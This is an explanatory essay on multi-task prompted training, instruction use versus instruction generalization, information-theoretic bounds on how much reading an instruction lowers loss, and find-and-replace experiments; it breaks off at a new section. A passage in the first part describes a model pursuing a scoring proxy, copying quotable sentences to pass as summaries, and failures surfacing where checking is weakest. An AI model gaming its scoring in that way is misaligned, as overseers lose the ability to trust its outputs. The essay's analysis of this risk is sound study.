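# Multi-task training and instruction understanding: why training on many prompted tasks differs from training on one

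## The claim and the terms it needs

Multi-task prompted training means training one model on a mixture of tasks, with each example's prompt describing the task in words. The prompt consists of an instruction, which describes what to do, and an input, which is the text, picture or table to do it to. In single-task training, every example calls for the same kind of output, so the instruction stays constant or the developer leaves it out.

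Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of film reviews, each preceded by the instruction "Say whether this review is positive or negative." The model can get every answer right by learning a rule that maps reviews to one-word labels and ignores the instruction. The same rule would work if the instruction were replaced with a line from a weather forecast.

Now suppose the developer keeps the reviews but varies the sentence, using it to request sometimes a label, sometimes a French translation and sometimes a one-line summary. Each review now has three possible right answers, and only the sentence shows which one the developer wants. A model can be right every time only if its output depends on the sentence. If it ignores the sentence, it will be wrong most of the time, however well it translates.

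The general claim is that mixing tasks in this way rewards understanding the instruction, while training on one task does not. This is the usual explanation of why models trained on many described tasks also carry out requests that were not in their training. The reasoning holds only if the instruction supplies information that the input lacks, which information theory can measure in bits. If the developer had asked for summaries only of long reviews and translations only of short ones, the model could have inferred the task from the review's length and ignored the instruction, as it could when trained on one task. The word "understanding" is also ambiguous, because it covers several claims that need different evidence.

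### Training and testing

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, point out that this mainly teaches the model to produce plausible continuations, so it does not guarantee that the model will work out which task a user has in mind. For example, a page that opens with a request for a translation might plausibly continue with a second request instead of the translation.

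Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* for fine-tuning on a collection of datasets described by instructions. According to a course at UMass, each example contains a prompt and either the response the developer wants or some response with a rating.

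When the data contain the right response, training uses many small adjustments to lower a loss, a number that is higher when the model gives less probability to the right answers. When there is only a score for what the model produced, training raises a reward. The essay *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) gives the standard reinforcement learning set-up, in which a policy is a probability distribution over actions given the state of the world, p(a | s), and the aim is to maximize the sum of rewards over an episode. The objective is part of the starting state. For a present-day robot, it can be a written command, such as "flatten the towel" or "hang the towel", the two examples used in a Stanford course (2026). Saying that training "rewards" something usually covers both lowering a loss and raising a reward.

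In a zero-shot test, the model gets an instruction and an input, with no worked examples in the prompt and no further training. A few-shot test adds a handful of worked examples. A held-out task is one that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. How much a test on a held-out task proves depends on how broadly the developer defines a task. For a model trained to label film reviews, unseen film reviews are only new examples, while restaurant reviews are a new dataset but hardly a new task. Wei and colleagues used a broad definition, sorting their datasets into clusters by type of task and counting a dataset as unseen only if the fine-tuning mixture contained nothing from any cluster to which it belonged.

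Even that rule applies only to fine-tuning. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) observed in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that pretraining text may explicitly contain the same task. Many websites, for example, consist of trivia questions with their answers, and such a page is training data for question answering even if the developer later holds that task out.

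### Where the idea came from

People wrote instructions for machines to interpret long before language models could use them. In their survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2024) trace the practice back to semantic parsers, which turned a sentence such as "Move any top card to an empty free cell" into a logical formula that a computer could execute. Most of these parsers served a single task. In machine learning, researchers instead conveyed the task by giving a system thousands of labelled examples. The survey calls this example-driven learning and notes that the resulting system handles new instances of its own task but no other tasks.

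*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), from Salesforce Research, was an early attempt to put many tasks into words for a single network. It took ten tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews, translating English to German and summarizing news articles, and recast every example as a question, a context and an answer. Earlier models were usually built for a particular task, such as translation. Here, because the question stated the task, one network could handle all ten with no part reserved for a particular task. McCann and colleagues also expected that a model could handle completely new tasks "through different but related task descriptions".

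Their set-up had a weakness here, because for a task like translation the question was the same in every example. *Ask me in your own words*, a later paper on paraphrasing these questions, stresses that they were deliberately written as full grammatical sentences rather than wake-up words (the fixed phrases that switch on a voice assistant), so that people could pose new tasks as new questions. But a question that never varies within its task can still work as a wake-up word, because the network only needs to tell that string of words from the others to score well.

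A year after the decathlon, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-2 by Radford, Wu and colleagues, expressed this idea in terms of probabilities. The paper says that learning a single task amounts to estimating p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general system should be able to perform many tasks "even for the same input", so it should model p(output | input, task). The film reviews with three possible requests are an example. Specifying the task requires no special machinery, since a translation example can be a single sequence of text containing the words "translate to french", then the English, then the French.

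Radford and colleagues suspected that the common practice of training on one task, with data from one domain, was a major reason why the systems of their day generalized poorly. They looked to pretraining for a remedy rather than to more labelled tasks. If each pairing of a dataset with an objective counts as a single training example, they argued, a model may need hundreds or thousands of pairings to learn anything general, and the two most ambitious collections at the time held 10 and 17. Ordinary web pages already contain tasks that people perform in passing, such as a French phrase followed by its English meaning, and a large enough model might learn to infer the task because doing so helps it predict the text.

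By 2021 two groups had returned to labelled tasks and gathered about sixty datasets each. Wei and colleagues at Google, who called their model FLAN, hypothesized that a model trained with supervision to perform tasks described in instructions will learn to follow instructions, even for tasks it has not seen. Sanh and colleagues, whose model was T0, distinguished explicit multitask learning from the implicit kind, a by-product of pretraining that the GPT-2 paper relied on. They asked whether explicit multitask learning could directly produce the same generalization.

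Sanh et al. (2021) named a leading hypothesis for why training on many prompted tasks might help models generalize, which is that models learn to understand prompts as task instructions, but they did not endorse it. They claimed only that prompts are a natural format for multitask training and that the format empirically supports generalization. One reason for their caution was a paper from the month before, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), which shared an author, Albert Webson, and directly challenged the hypothesis.

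### What "understanding" an instruction could mean

Webson and Pavlick imagine a person who is shown two sentences, asked to answer 0 or 1, and paid for right answers without being told the question. The person will need many attempts to discover it. If they are told that the question is whether the first sentence establishes the second, they will need few or none. So if a model understands instructions as people do, it should perform better with a clear instruction than with a misleading one, an irrelevant remark, or no instruction.

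This expectation is sensible, but it concerns one part of what people mean by "understand". Someone who says that a model understands its instructions may mean that the instructions affect what it does, that it can carry out new ones, or that it is trying to do what they ask. These claims are easy to confuse because all three are nearly always true of a competent and willing human assistant. In a trained model, one can be true when another is false, so each needs its own test.

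Instruction use, the most modest claim, means that the model's output changes when the instruction changes and the input stays the same. To test this, Farajidizaji and Raina give a model the same input twice, once with the ordinary instruction and once with one that conflicts with the habitual response. For a film review, the ordinary instruction asks for the sentiment and the conflicting one asks for the opposite sentiment. For a sum, the conflicting instruction asks for twice the answer. They then count how often the model repeats its original answer under the conflicting instruction, using only the examples it got right under the ordinary one. Without this restriction, a model that cannot do the sum would appear to follow the conflicting instruction merely because it did not give the correct sum.

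A test can also fail if something other than the instruction reveals the task. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) prevents this in a setting with three possible tasks, where the prompt also contains worked examples. Every worked example maps (0, 0) to 0, which is correct for all three tasks. The three tasks give different answers on the test inputs, so only the instruction determines which answer is correct. Addition and multiplication, for instance, both give 0 for (0, 0), but they give 5 and 6 for (2, 3).

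Instruction generalization is the claim that the model carries out instructions for tasks absent from its training. Instruction use does not imply it. The film-review model might use its three instructions only to select among the three tasks it learned. In that case, the codes A, B and C would have worked as well, and a request to list the actors named in the review would get a label, a translation or a summary. The natural test is zero-shot performance on held-out tasks, but a good score can mislead if the model can recognize the new task from its input. For example, a question followed by four lettered options hardly needs an instruction. A stronger test gives the model several new instructions for the same input, such as asking it to list the actors in a review, rewrite the text for a child and pick out the longest sentence.

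The claim that the instruction serves as the model's goal goes further than either. It holds that the model's behaviour is directed at what the instruction asks, even where a substitute would score as well. Suppose that during training a program scored summaries of reviews by counting the words they shared with a human-written summary. Copying a review's most quotable sentences might score nearly as well as summarizing it, and on ordinary reviews the two policies would be hard to tell apart. Both policies use the instruction, since neither produces a summary when the prompt asks for a translation, and both could extend to new kinds of text. To separate them, a tester needs a case where their outputs differ, such as a review that opens with three sentences of lavish praise and takes it all back at the end. Copying would report the praise. The tester would also have to ask the model separately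 what the critic concluded, since a summary that misses the reversal might reflect poor reading rather than a misdirected aim. Even a good summary would not prove that the model aims at what the instruction asks, because the model could be following a substitute that this review did not expose.

### Why the difference matters in practice

Developers, and the people who oversee deployed models, do much of their steering by putting rules in the prompt and expecting the model to follow them. If the model lacks instruction use with respect to a rule, that rule has no effect. This can go unnoticed for a long time when the rule asks for what the model does anyway, because compliance and habit then look identical. The rules that matter are the ones that ask for something else. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on such requests, which run against the conventions of their training data, such as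 working code without comments or a long essay without paragraph breaks.

A model that follows every rule of the kinds it saw in training may still mishandle a new rule on a matter that nobody foresaw. If the model's behaviour aims at a substitute for what the rules require, failures will tend to appear where checking is weakest, which is also where an overseer has to rely most on the written instruction. The remedies differ too. Varying the instruction over the same inputs addresses a failure to use the instruction, and a wider range of tasks may address a failure to generalize, but if the scoring favours a substitute, more training under the same scoring could entrench it. Good results on held-out tasks therefore don't by themselves show that the model is trying to do what people ask of it.

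## When reading the instruction lowers the training loss

In the film-review example with three possible requests, a model that ignores the instruction is wrong roughly two-thirds of the time, so its training loss is higher than it needs to be. Information theory gives the size of this excess loss for any mixture of tasks, and the excess is zero for some mixtures of many tasks.

### The saving in bits

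In each example, X is the input, T is the instruction and Y is the correct output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and its log loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to Y. The loss is 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is 1/2 and 2 bits if it is 1/4. Training lowers the average loss over the examples.

A model that isn't given the instruction minimizes its average loss by assigning each output the probability that it is correct for the given input. The loss is then H(Y|X), the conditional entropy of the output given the input, which measures how uncertain the correct output remains once the input is known. No such model can have a lower loss, because its average loss equals H(Y|X) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative.

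If the model is given the instruction, the same reasoning gives a minimum loss of H(Y|X,T), the uncertainty about the output that remains when both the input and the instruction are known. This is rarely zero for free text, since a sentence has several good translations and a vague request leaves open what the user wanted. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) analyzes vague requests formally and finds that some error remains even in the limit when the prompt doesn't fully reveal the task.

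The difference between the two minima is the conditional mutual information:

I(Y;T|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,T)

The conditional mutual information I(Y;T|X) is the number of bits the instruction T gives about the correct output Y once the input X is known. It is also the most that reading the instruction can lower the average loss. It can't be negative, because a model that sees the instruction can always ignore it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formally require the sets of models they consider to allow this. They define entropy relative to such a set as the smallest expected loss that any model in it can reach, and show that this equals the ordinary entropy when the set contains every possible model. A real network has a fixed size and design, so its loss may never get as low as H(Y|X,T).

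*Task–Specificity Score* (2026) applies the idea to single examples to measure how much the instructions in a tuning dataset matter. It compares the probability a model gives the recorded response under its own instruction with the average probability under other plausible instructions for the same input. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the response is four times as likely under its own instruction, which gives a score of 2 bits. A generic paragraph that could answer almost any request about the input scores near zero. The score is a rough guide. It can exceed the information it approximates because the average leaves out the true instruction. It also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, so a model that ignored instructions would give every example a score of zero.

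### Two tasks on the same sentences

Suppose a training set contains English and French sentences, each clearly positive or negative. Each sentence appears equally often with an instruction to give its sentiment and an instruction to name its language. For "Quel film magnifique", the correct output is "positive" or "French", depending on the instruction. Without the instruction, even a model that can identify both sentiment and language perfectly can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 1/2, which gives a loss of 1 bit per example. A model that reads the instruction can reduce the loss to zero.

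If every example asks for the sentiment, reading the instruction does not lower the loss. It also does not help if the developer always asks for the sentiment of film reviews and the language of weather reports, because a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can infer the task from the input. Suppose instead that one example in ten has an input that the developer uses equally often for both tasks, while the other inputs reveal the task. Reading the instruction then lowers the loss by 1 bit on those examples and by nothing on the others, or by 0.1 bit on average.

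How much reading the instruction lowers the loss also depends on each task's share of the examples. Suppose both tasks again use all the sentences, but 95% of the examples ask for the sentiment and 5% ask for the language. Without the instruction, the best model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the sentiment label and 0.05 to the language. Its loss is 0.07 bits on each sentiment example and 4.3 bits on each language example, an average of about 0.29 bits.

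| Training mixture | Bits saved per example by reading the instruction | Best accuracy without reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 0 | 100% |
| Both tasks in equal shares, all sentences shared | 1 | 50% |
| Both tasks, no sentences shared | 0 | 100% |
| Both tasks in equal shares, 10% of examples on shared sentences | 0.1 | 95% |
| 95% sentiment and 5% language, all sentences shared | 0.29 | 95% |

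A model that never reads its instructions can reach the same accuracy on the last two mixtures, but reading them lowers the log loss almost three times as much in the 95/5 mixture. In the other mixture, only a tenth of the examples are ambiguous, so a model that ignores the instructions can recognize those examples and hedge only on them. In the 95/5 mixture, any example might be one of the rare ones, so the model has to hedge on all of them.

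Adding tasks on the same inputs increases the saving slowly. When k equally common tasks all give different answers, the saving is log₂ k bits, which is 1.58 bits for the three requests about film reviews and 4 bits for sixteen requests. The tasks must have different answers for the instruction to help. "Is this review positive?" and "Does the reviewer recommend the film?" have the same answer for nearly every review, so telling them apart barely lowers the loss.

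*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) proves a general version of this condition for policies that pursue a given goal. If the probability of some set of actions varies with the goal while everything else the policy sees stays the same, the conditional mutual information is at least twice the average variance of that probability. In the two-task mixture, the probability that the answer is a sentiment label is 1 under one instruction and 0 under the other. The variance is 1/4, so the bound is half a nat, or 0.72 bits, while the true value is 1 bit. The bound is loose, but it shows that reading the instruction lowers the loss whenever instructions disagree on the same input.

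Researchers met the same condition earlier in meta-learning, which trains models to pick up a new task from a few worked examples instead of an instruction. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, call tasks "mutually exclusive" if no single model can solve them all at once, such as labelling dogs 0 and cats 1 in one task and the reverse in another. They prove that a developer can create such tasks by reversibly scrambling the answers with a random key, which raises the uncertainty about the answer given the input by exactly the entropy of the key. Swapping the dog and cat labels on a coin flip adds 1 bit, which the model can recover only from the worked examples. A developer can do much the same with instructions by giving every input a second instruction with a conflicting answer.

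The reduction in loss is harder to see when responses are long. A language model learns to predict each token of a response given the correct earlier tokens. If the response to a film review opens in French, the model can tell from the first words that the task was translation, without using the instruction. Most of the 1.58-bit reduction therefore comes from the first word or two. The rest of a one-line summary might add tens of bits to the loss because there are many ways to word it. So the instruction can matter a great deal to whether the answer is right and still account for a small part of the average loss.

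### The same gap in rewards

Where training raises a reward, the natural comparison is between two policies. One reads the instruction and takes the best action for each pair of input and instruction. The other sees only the input, and has to pick whatever action does best on average over the instructions that come with it. Writing r(x,t,a) for the reward of action a, the gap in expected reward is

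E[max over a of r(X,T,a)] − E[max over a of E[r(X,T,a) | X]]

If each right answer earns one point, the second term is the right-hand column of the table. Reading the instruction gains 0.5 points per example in the equal mixture and 0.05 in the 95/5 mixture. When an episode has many steps, we have to compare whole policies, because each action affects which situations come later.

The gap is never negative, and it is zero whenever one action is best under every instruction that accompanies an input. Unlike the count of bits, the gap depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If answering the wrong question lost a hundred points, ignoring the instruction in the 95/5 mixture would greatly lower the average score.

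*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) uses a measure from reinforcement learning that is easy to confuse with I(Y;T|X). The measure is I(A;G|S), where G is the goal, S the state and A the agent's action. It equals the average divergence between the agent's policy for a given goal and a "base policy", which is the agent's policy averaged over goals. The paper likens the base policy to the agent's habit when it doesn't know the goal. I(A;G|S) measures how much the agent's actions depend on the goal, whereas I(Y;T|X) measures how much reading the instruction can lower the training loss. I(Y;T|X) can therefore be high even when the model hasn't learned to read the instruction.

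A developer can also penalize a policy for using goal information. *InfoBot* (2019) does this, so its policy uses the goal only where the benefit outweighs the penalty and otherwise follows a default. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but if learning to read instructions is slow or difficult, a model might similarly ignore them when reading them would lower the loss only slightly.

### When the input gives the task away

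Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also count the saving from the other side:

I(Y;T|X) = H(T|X) − H(T|X,Y) ≤ H(T|X)

Reading the instruction can't lower the training loss by more than H(T|X), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the input is known. A collection of sixty datasets in equal shares, each with its own instruction, has an entropy of log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, over its instructions. But if reviews always come with the sentiment request, articles always come with the summary request, and so on, then H(T|X) is close to zero, and so is the reduction in loss. This is the input shortcut, in which the model can work out the task from the input without reading the instruction. Adding sixty more datasets that follow the same pattern would leave the reduction close to zero.

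Rewording the instruction does not by itself make reading it lower the training loss. Writing the sentiment request in a thousand different ways can raise H(T|X) by almost 10 bits, but they all call for the same label. The relevant uncertainty is about which task the developer wants.

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) described the shortcut for worked examples. In its illustration, a model is given pictures of objects and has to report how far each object has turned from its standard pose, which the worked examples show. If the training set contains few objects, the model can memorize a standard pose for each, recognize the object in the picture and ignore the worked examples. It does well on new pictures of the same objects. For a new object, it has no memorized pose to use, and the worked examples that would supply one don't affect its answer.

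Robotics has produced the sharpest statement for instructions in words. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, start from the way people record robot demonstrations: one verbal command goes with a long series of camera frames, and similar frames seldom appear under different commands. They therefore assume that a frame nearly determines the command, as when a visible drawer suggests opening or closing it. In symbols, H(T|X) ≤ ε for some small ε. It follows that

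H(Y|X,T) ≤ H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|X,T) + ε

so the best policy that looks only at the picture has a loss at most ε above the best policy that also takes in the command. The mathematics is sound, and the weight rests on the assumption about the data. Even the drawer shows that it needs checking, because a half-open drawer leaves a whole bit undecided.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound but draws a stronger conclusion than it supports. The paper argues that when the scene fixes the command, the mutual information must be zero, "theoretically preventing the model from learning any dependency" between command and action beyond what the scene already supplies. But if each scene in the training data has only one command, I(A;T|X) on those data is zero for every possible model, even one that follows the command and ignores the scene, because the command never varies while the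 scene stays fixed. A model's response to a different command in the same scene depends on how it handles pairs that were absent from training. The bound shows that training doesn't penalize a policy for ignoring commands, but it doesn't show whether the trained policy will ignore them.

### Whether training takes the shortcut

Everything so far is a theorem about the lowest loss a model could reach, given a description of the data. Predicting how a trained network will behave also requires assumptions about how networks learn. The robot argument assumes that training is biased toward the simpler solution. Xu, Zhu and colleagues say that a policy using only the picture is simpler because it leaves out an input, and that training therefore ends at that policy. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the bound and adds that gradient descent is biased toward the picture-only policy when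 the part of the network that produces actions starts from random values. Neither paper derives this bias from how gradient descent works, but both support it with robot experiments, which are a better reason to take it seriously than the bound.

Researchers disagree about which solution is simpler. Yin and colleagues argue that a model that ignores its worked examples is more complex, because its weights have to store everything it needs to know about every training task. They therefore propose penalizing the information in the weights, which pushes the model toward taking that information from the worked examples. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021), which addresses the same problem, instead describes the simplest solution as a single function that solves all the tasks.

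The two measures of simplicity disagree because one counts the inputs a function depends on, while the other measures how much its weights must store. A robot policy that ignores commands depends on fewer inputs, but it must store which job belongs to which scene. A policy that uses the commands must store what the words mean, though a pretrained language model supplies much of that at the start. We therefore can't predict from simplicity alone which policy training will produce.

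Yin and colleagues found that two standard meta-learning methods frequently ignored the worked examples, even though the researchers considered this the more complex solution. Rajendran and colleagues used image benchmarks in which a class's label normally changes from task to task, but fixed the labels so that a model could classify a picture without the examples. On Mini-ImageNet, where the model sorts pictures into five classes, accuracy on new classes was 30% with fixed labels. It rose to 43% when they shuffled the labels within the same groups of classes, and to 46% when they also mixed the groups. Most of the improvement came from making the tasks conflict rather than from making them more varied.

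On Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, their models reached 98% whether or not the characters' labels changed between tasks, as long as training stopped early enough. So models don't always learn a shortcut that is available to them. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that enough training data can keep them from learning it. All of these results concern worked examples, and they apply to written instructions only by analogy.

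*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) gives the assumption more graded support. For policies that receive a target state as their goal, the mutual information between action and goal falls as the goals in training lie further ahead. The trained policies also become less sensitive to the goal, meaning that a small change in the goal alters the action less, and relatively more sensitive to the current state. This shift appears whether the policies are trained by imitation or on rewards. The goal here is a state rather than a sentence, but the pattern is what one would expect if networks use a signal roughly in proportion to how informative it is.

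The size of the training set also matters, because H(T|X) describes the whole distribution the developer samples from. In a finite sample where no sentence repeats, each sentence appears with only one instruction, so a large enough network could memorize every answer without reading the instructions. This is possible even in the equal mixture, where the instruction provides a full bit of information. Such a model would get about half of new sentences wrong, so ordinary testing would expose it. A developer can prevent this during training by pairing each sentence with both instructions, since no model can then fit the conflicting answers from the sentence alone.

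Even when reading the instruction would lower the loss a lot, training may not find a solution that does so. Radford and colleagues made this distinction when they argued that models could learn tasks from web text. The loss on a whole passage includes the loss on the answers inside it, so a model that reaches the lowest possible loss on the passage also reaches it on the answers. The practical problem was training a network to that minimum. In preliminary experiments, their larger models learned several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision. The number of tasks a network needs before it starts to generalize also has to be measured, and experiments on small models trained from scratch have given some figures.

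### Instructions as codes

Even when tasks conflict on shared inputs, so that reading the instruction lowers the loss a lot, a model that reads its instructions may treat them as arbitrary codes. If every instruction in the training set were replaced with a unique number, say 1 for the sentiment request and 2 for the language request, the conditional mutual information and the lowest possible loss would stay the same. A model that stores a table from instruction strings to tasks can therefore score as well in training as one that understands the sentences, but it can't look up the task for an instruction that isn't in the table.

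Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make the same observation about the internal representations of language models. Replacing each sentence with a unique integer preserves all of the sentence's mutual information with any property one might want to predict. BERT, a widely used language model, computes a representation that contains no more information than the integer but is far more useful.

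Some multi-task systems have openly used codes to mark tasks. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the model T5, marks each task with a short prefix. For instance, the prefix "mnli" is the abbreviated name of a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. The paper observes that the model can easily learn to output one of the valid labels when given that prefix. The four letters don't describe the task, so the model has to learn what they stand for from the examples. A full sentence can also work as a code if it never varies within its task, like the translation question in the decathlon.

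Rajendran and colleagues distinguish the two failures for worked examples. In memorization overfitting, the worked examples don't affect the model's answer. In learner overfitting, the model uses them successfully on the training tasks but not on new ones. They note that learner overfitting can occur even when the tasks are mutually exclusive. The same applies to instructions. Training on tasks that require different answers to the same input can make a model use its instructions, but the model may still fail to follow new ones.

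There are reasons to expect a model to learn more than a table of codes. If each request has a thousand wordings, the table needs a thousand entries per task, while a rule based on what the wordings have in common covers them all. A pretrained model also starts with similar representations for sentences of similar meaning. The theory of usable information from Xu and colleagues can express this advantage. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text in the ordinary sense, but a reader with limited computing power can extract almost none of it. Similarly, a pretrained network may learn to connect "Translate this into French" with French output much more easily than it would learn to connect the number 4,817 with it. If so, training could favour the solution based on meaning even though both solutions reach the same minimum loss.

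That is a plausible hypothesis about the network's starting point, but the loss alone can't confirm it or rule out partial solutions. If "French" appears in every translation request and in no other instruction, a model can reach the lowest loss by translating into French whenever it sees the word. It would then respond to "Summarize this review without using any French" with a translation. A tester has to use instructions that were not in the training data to detect this.

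### What the derivation leaves out about goals

Y is whatever output the training data record as correct, and r is whatever the scoring program rewards. If the program that scores summaries favours copied sentences, as in the earlier example, the calculation is the same with those sentences in place of Y. The instruction is still worth 1.58 bits per review, because the model has to know when to copy, when to translate and when to give a label. Training then rewards the model for reading the instruction closely, even when the rewarded output isn't what the instruction asked for.

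Even with faultless training data, two models that give outputs the same probabilities on every training example have the same log loss, whatever each model aims at, because the loss depends only on those probabilities. The two models would also earn equal scores under a reward based on outputs. Any claim that training produces one model rather than the other therefore needs a further premise about how networks learn, which neither I(Y;T|X) nor the gap in rewards provides.

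## Experiments with small models trained from scratch

Researchers can rule out help from pretraining by training a small network from random starting weights on tasks they invent. They then know every task the network has seen, and they can vary the number of tasks while keeping the total number of examples fixed. But the tasks are artificial, so the results may not hold for requests in ordinary language.

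### Find-and-replace rules as instructions

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, used find-and-replace rules as instructions. Each prompt contains three strings of lowercase letters: x, y and z. The first two specify the rule, which is to replace the leftmost occurrence of x in the input z with y. For example, the rule iss → art turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", leaving the second "iss" unchanged.

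They chose this task because an ordered list of such rules, called a Markov algorithm, can carry out any computation. A network that always applied new rules correctly could therefore, in principle, run any program. In the experiments, however, the network only has to apply one rule once.

The network was a small version of GPT-2 with six layers and four attention heads. Each training set had one million examples, so sets with more rules had fewer examples of each. The models were tested on 100,000 examples of rules that were not in the training set. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized to new ones, even though they saw each rule more than 3,000 times, while models trained on 1,000 rules or more always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. The change came sharply at around 400 rules, although the same paper elsewhere gives the number as 500. The three authors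 also reported these experiments in two longer papers, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) and *ONLY-IF* (2024).

A model trained on few rules could treat each one as a code, recognizing "iss → art" as one of 300 familiar strings and recalling its replacement. If inputs rarely contain the left-hand sides of two training rules, the model could also take the input shortcut, finding a familiar left-hand side in the input and replacing it from memory without reading the instruction. Both methods fail on new rules, so a score of zero on those rules doesn't show whether the model used the instruction at all.

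Each added rule also lengthens the table that both methods need. This could explain why more rules lead to generalization, but Zhang and colleagues offer no theory of why this happens and describe their results as empirical.

In a second version of the task, some inputs don't contain x, and the model should return them unchanged. For example, "Canada" has no "iss" to replace. Zhang and colleagues called these cases "no-ops" and varied their share of the data from 10% to 50%. Models trained on few rules returned every test input unchanged, including those that needed a replacement. Models again began to apply new rules correctly when trained on about 400 rules, and the share of no-ops made little difference.

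Zhang and colleagues attribute this default to how common and simple the no-ops are. In a set of 100,000 examples with 100 rules and 10% no-ops, returning the input unchanged is correct 10,000 times, about eleven times as often as any single rule's replacement. They scored no-ops and replacements separately. Otherwise, a model that never applies a rule would still score 50% on a test where half the examples are no-ops.

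### Uneven and narrow sets of rules

Real collections contain far more examples of some tasks than of others. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues kept the million examples but made a few rules common and most rare. Models trained on 10,000 or 100,000 rules lost little accuracy. With 1,000 rules, accuracy on new rules dropped steeply once the distribution became too uneven.

The paper's explanation is that more than half of the 1,000 rules then each make up less than 0.1% of the data and are "hardly visible", which effectively leaves the model with fewer than 500. But a rule just under 0.1% still has almost 1,000 examples, and in the larger sets a handful per rule was enough, so the scarcity of examples can't be the whole explanation. The model may also have little to gain from learning the general method, because it can get most of the training set right by memorizing the few common rules.

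The rules also have to differ from one another in the right ways. Zhang and colleagues built three narrow families of rules by restricting the strings that x and y could be:

- In the repeated family, each letter occurs several times in a row, as in "aaabbbccc".
- In the periodic family, a whole pattern repeats, as in "abcabc".
- In the mirrored family, a pattern alternates with its reverse, as in "abccbaabc".

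The researchers trained models on rules with many repetitions and tested them on rules with fewer repetitions or none. Models trained on one family could apply new rules with the same number of repetitions, but their accuracy on less restricted rules was always zero, even when more rules from that family were added. Combining the repeated and periodic families did not help. Models trained on all three families generalized to less restricted rules with high accuracy when the training set had 5,000 rules, but their accuracy was zero with 500.

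It isn't clear why training on two families failed when training on three succeeded. Training on a single family may have failed because the model learned a procedure that suits only that family. For example, if every letter in training comes in threes, a model can always succeed by copying the replacement in blocks of three identical letters, but this would fail on iss → art.

The variety of the inputs mattered too. Another experiment varied how many times x occurred in the training inputs, then tested the models on new rules with inputs containing 1 to 20 occurrences. Models trained on 1,000 rules reached 41% accuracy when every training input had a single occurrence, and 94% when the inputs had a mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 occurrences. At 500 rules, the mixture gave 62%, while no single number of occurrences gave more than 7%. The threshold of 400 rules therefore depends on the training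 inputs and is not a constant of the task.

The number of tasks here also depends on how a task is defined. In the paper, each rule is a separate instruction. But one could equally say that the network has a single task, "replace the first x in z with y", with x, y and z all as inputs, so that a new rule is only a new input. The networks learned to carry out an operation on strings they had never seen, which a table of codes can't do, but they did not learn to carry out a new kind of operation, such as deleting every vowel.

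### Rules for pretrained models

Pretrained language models can already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues needed harder tasks to test whether the pattern holds for these models. In one task, the model had to replace a word in a sentence with another word encrypted by a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet by the number of places given in the instruction. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 40,000 examples. When trained on few distinct instructions, it handled only the no-ops, much like the small networks. More distinct instructions improved its performance on the actual replacements.

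In *ONLY-IF*, the rules are algebraic identities. Given a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) and a long expression that contains (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², the model has to recognize that a stands for 2x + 5 and b for 3y − 6, then rewrite that part of the expression. This is harder than replacing a string because the letters in the rule don't appear in the same roles in the input. *ONLY-IF* fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another pretrained model, on 50,000 examples and varied the number of rules. Accuracy on identities not in the fine-tuning data increased with the number of rules, even though the model saw each rule applied to fewer expressions.

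Zhang and colleagues also trained Mistral to specialize in a chosen set of identities. They trained it on fairly simple expressions and tested it on more deeply nested ones. With the total number of examples fixed, replacing some of the specialist examples with examples of other identities improved accuracy on the chosen set. Replacing too many lowered it, because the model then had too little practice on the chosen identities.

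The effect in these experiments has the same direction as in the small networks. But the experiments can't show that the models learned to read an instruction because of the number of rules, since Llama-2 and Mistral had already been trained on a great deal of English and algebra.

A theoretical result also helps explain why a limited number of tasks can be enough. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), each task is a sequence of T steps with D possible operations at each step, so there are Dᵀ possible tasks. Ten operations and five steps give 100,000. The main theorem is that training on a number of tasks proportional to D, up to logarithmic factors, can be enough to generalize to all Dᵀ. Experiments on arithmetic and translation support it. The training tasks still have to cover the operations well, since a deliberately bad selection can prevent generalization.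 The theorem applies only to tasks built from shared operations, so it doesn't guarantee generalization to a request that needs an operation absent from the training tasks.

### English instructions for a small network

A find-and-replace rule contains the exact letters the network has to find and copy, but an English instruction does not contain the meanings of its words, so the network has to get them from another source. Riveland and Pouget (2024) tested several possible sources in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*.

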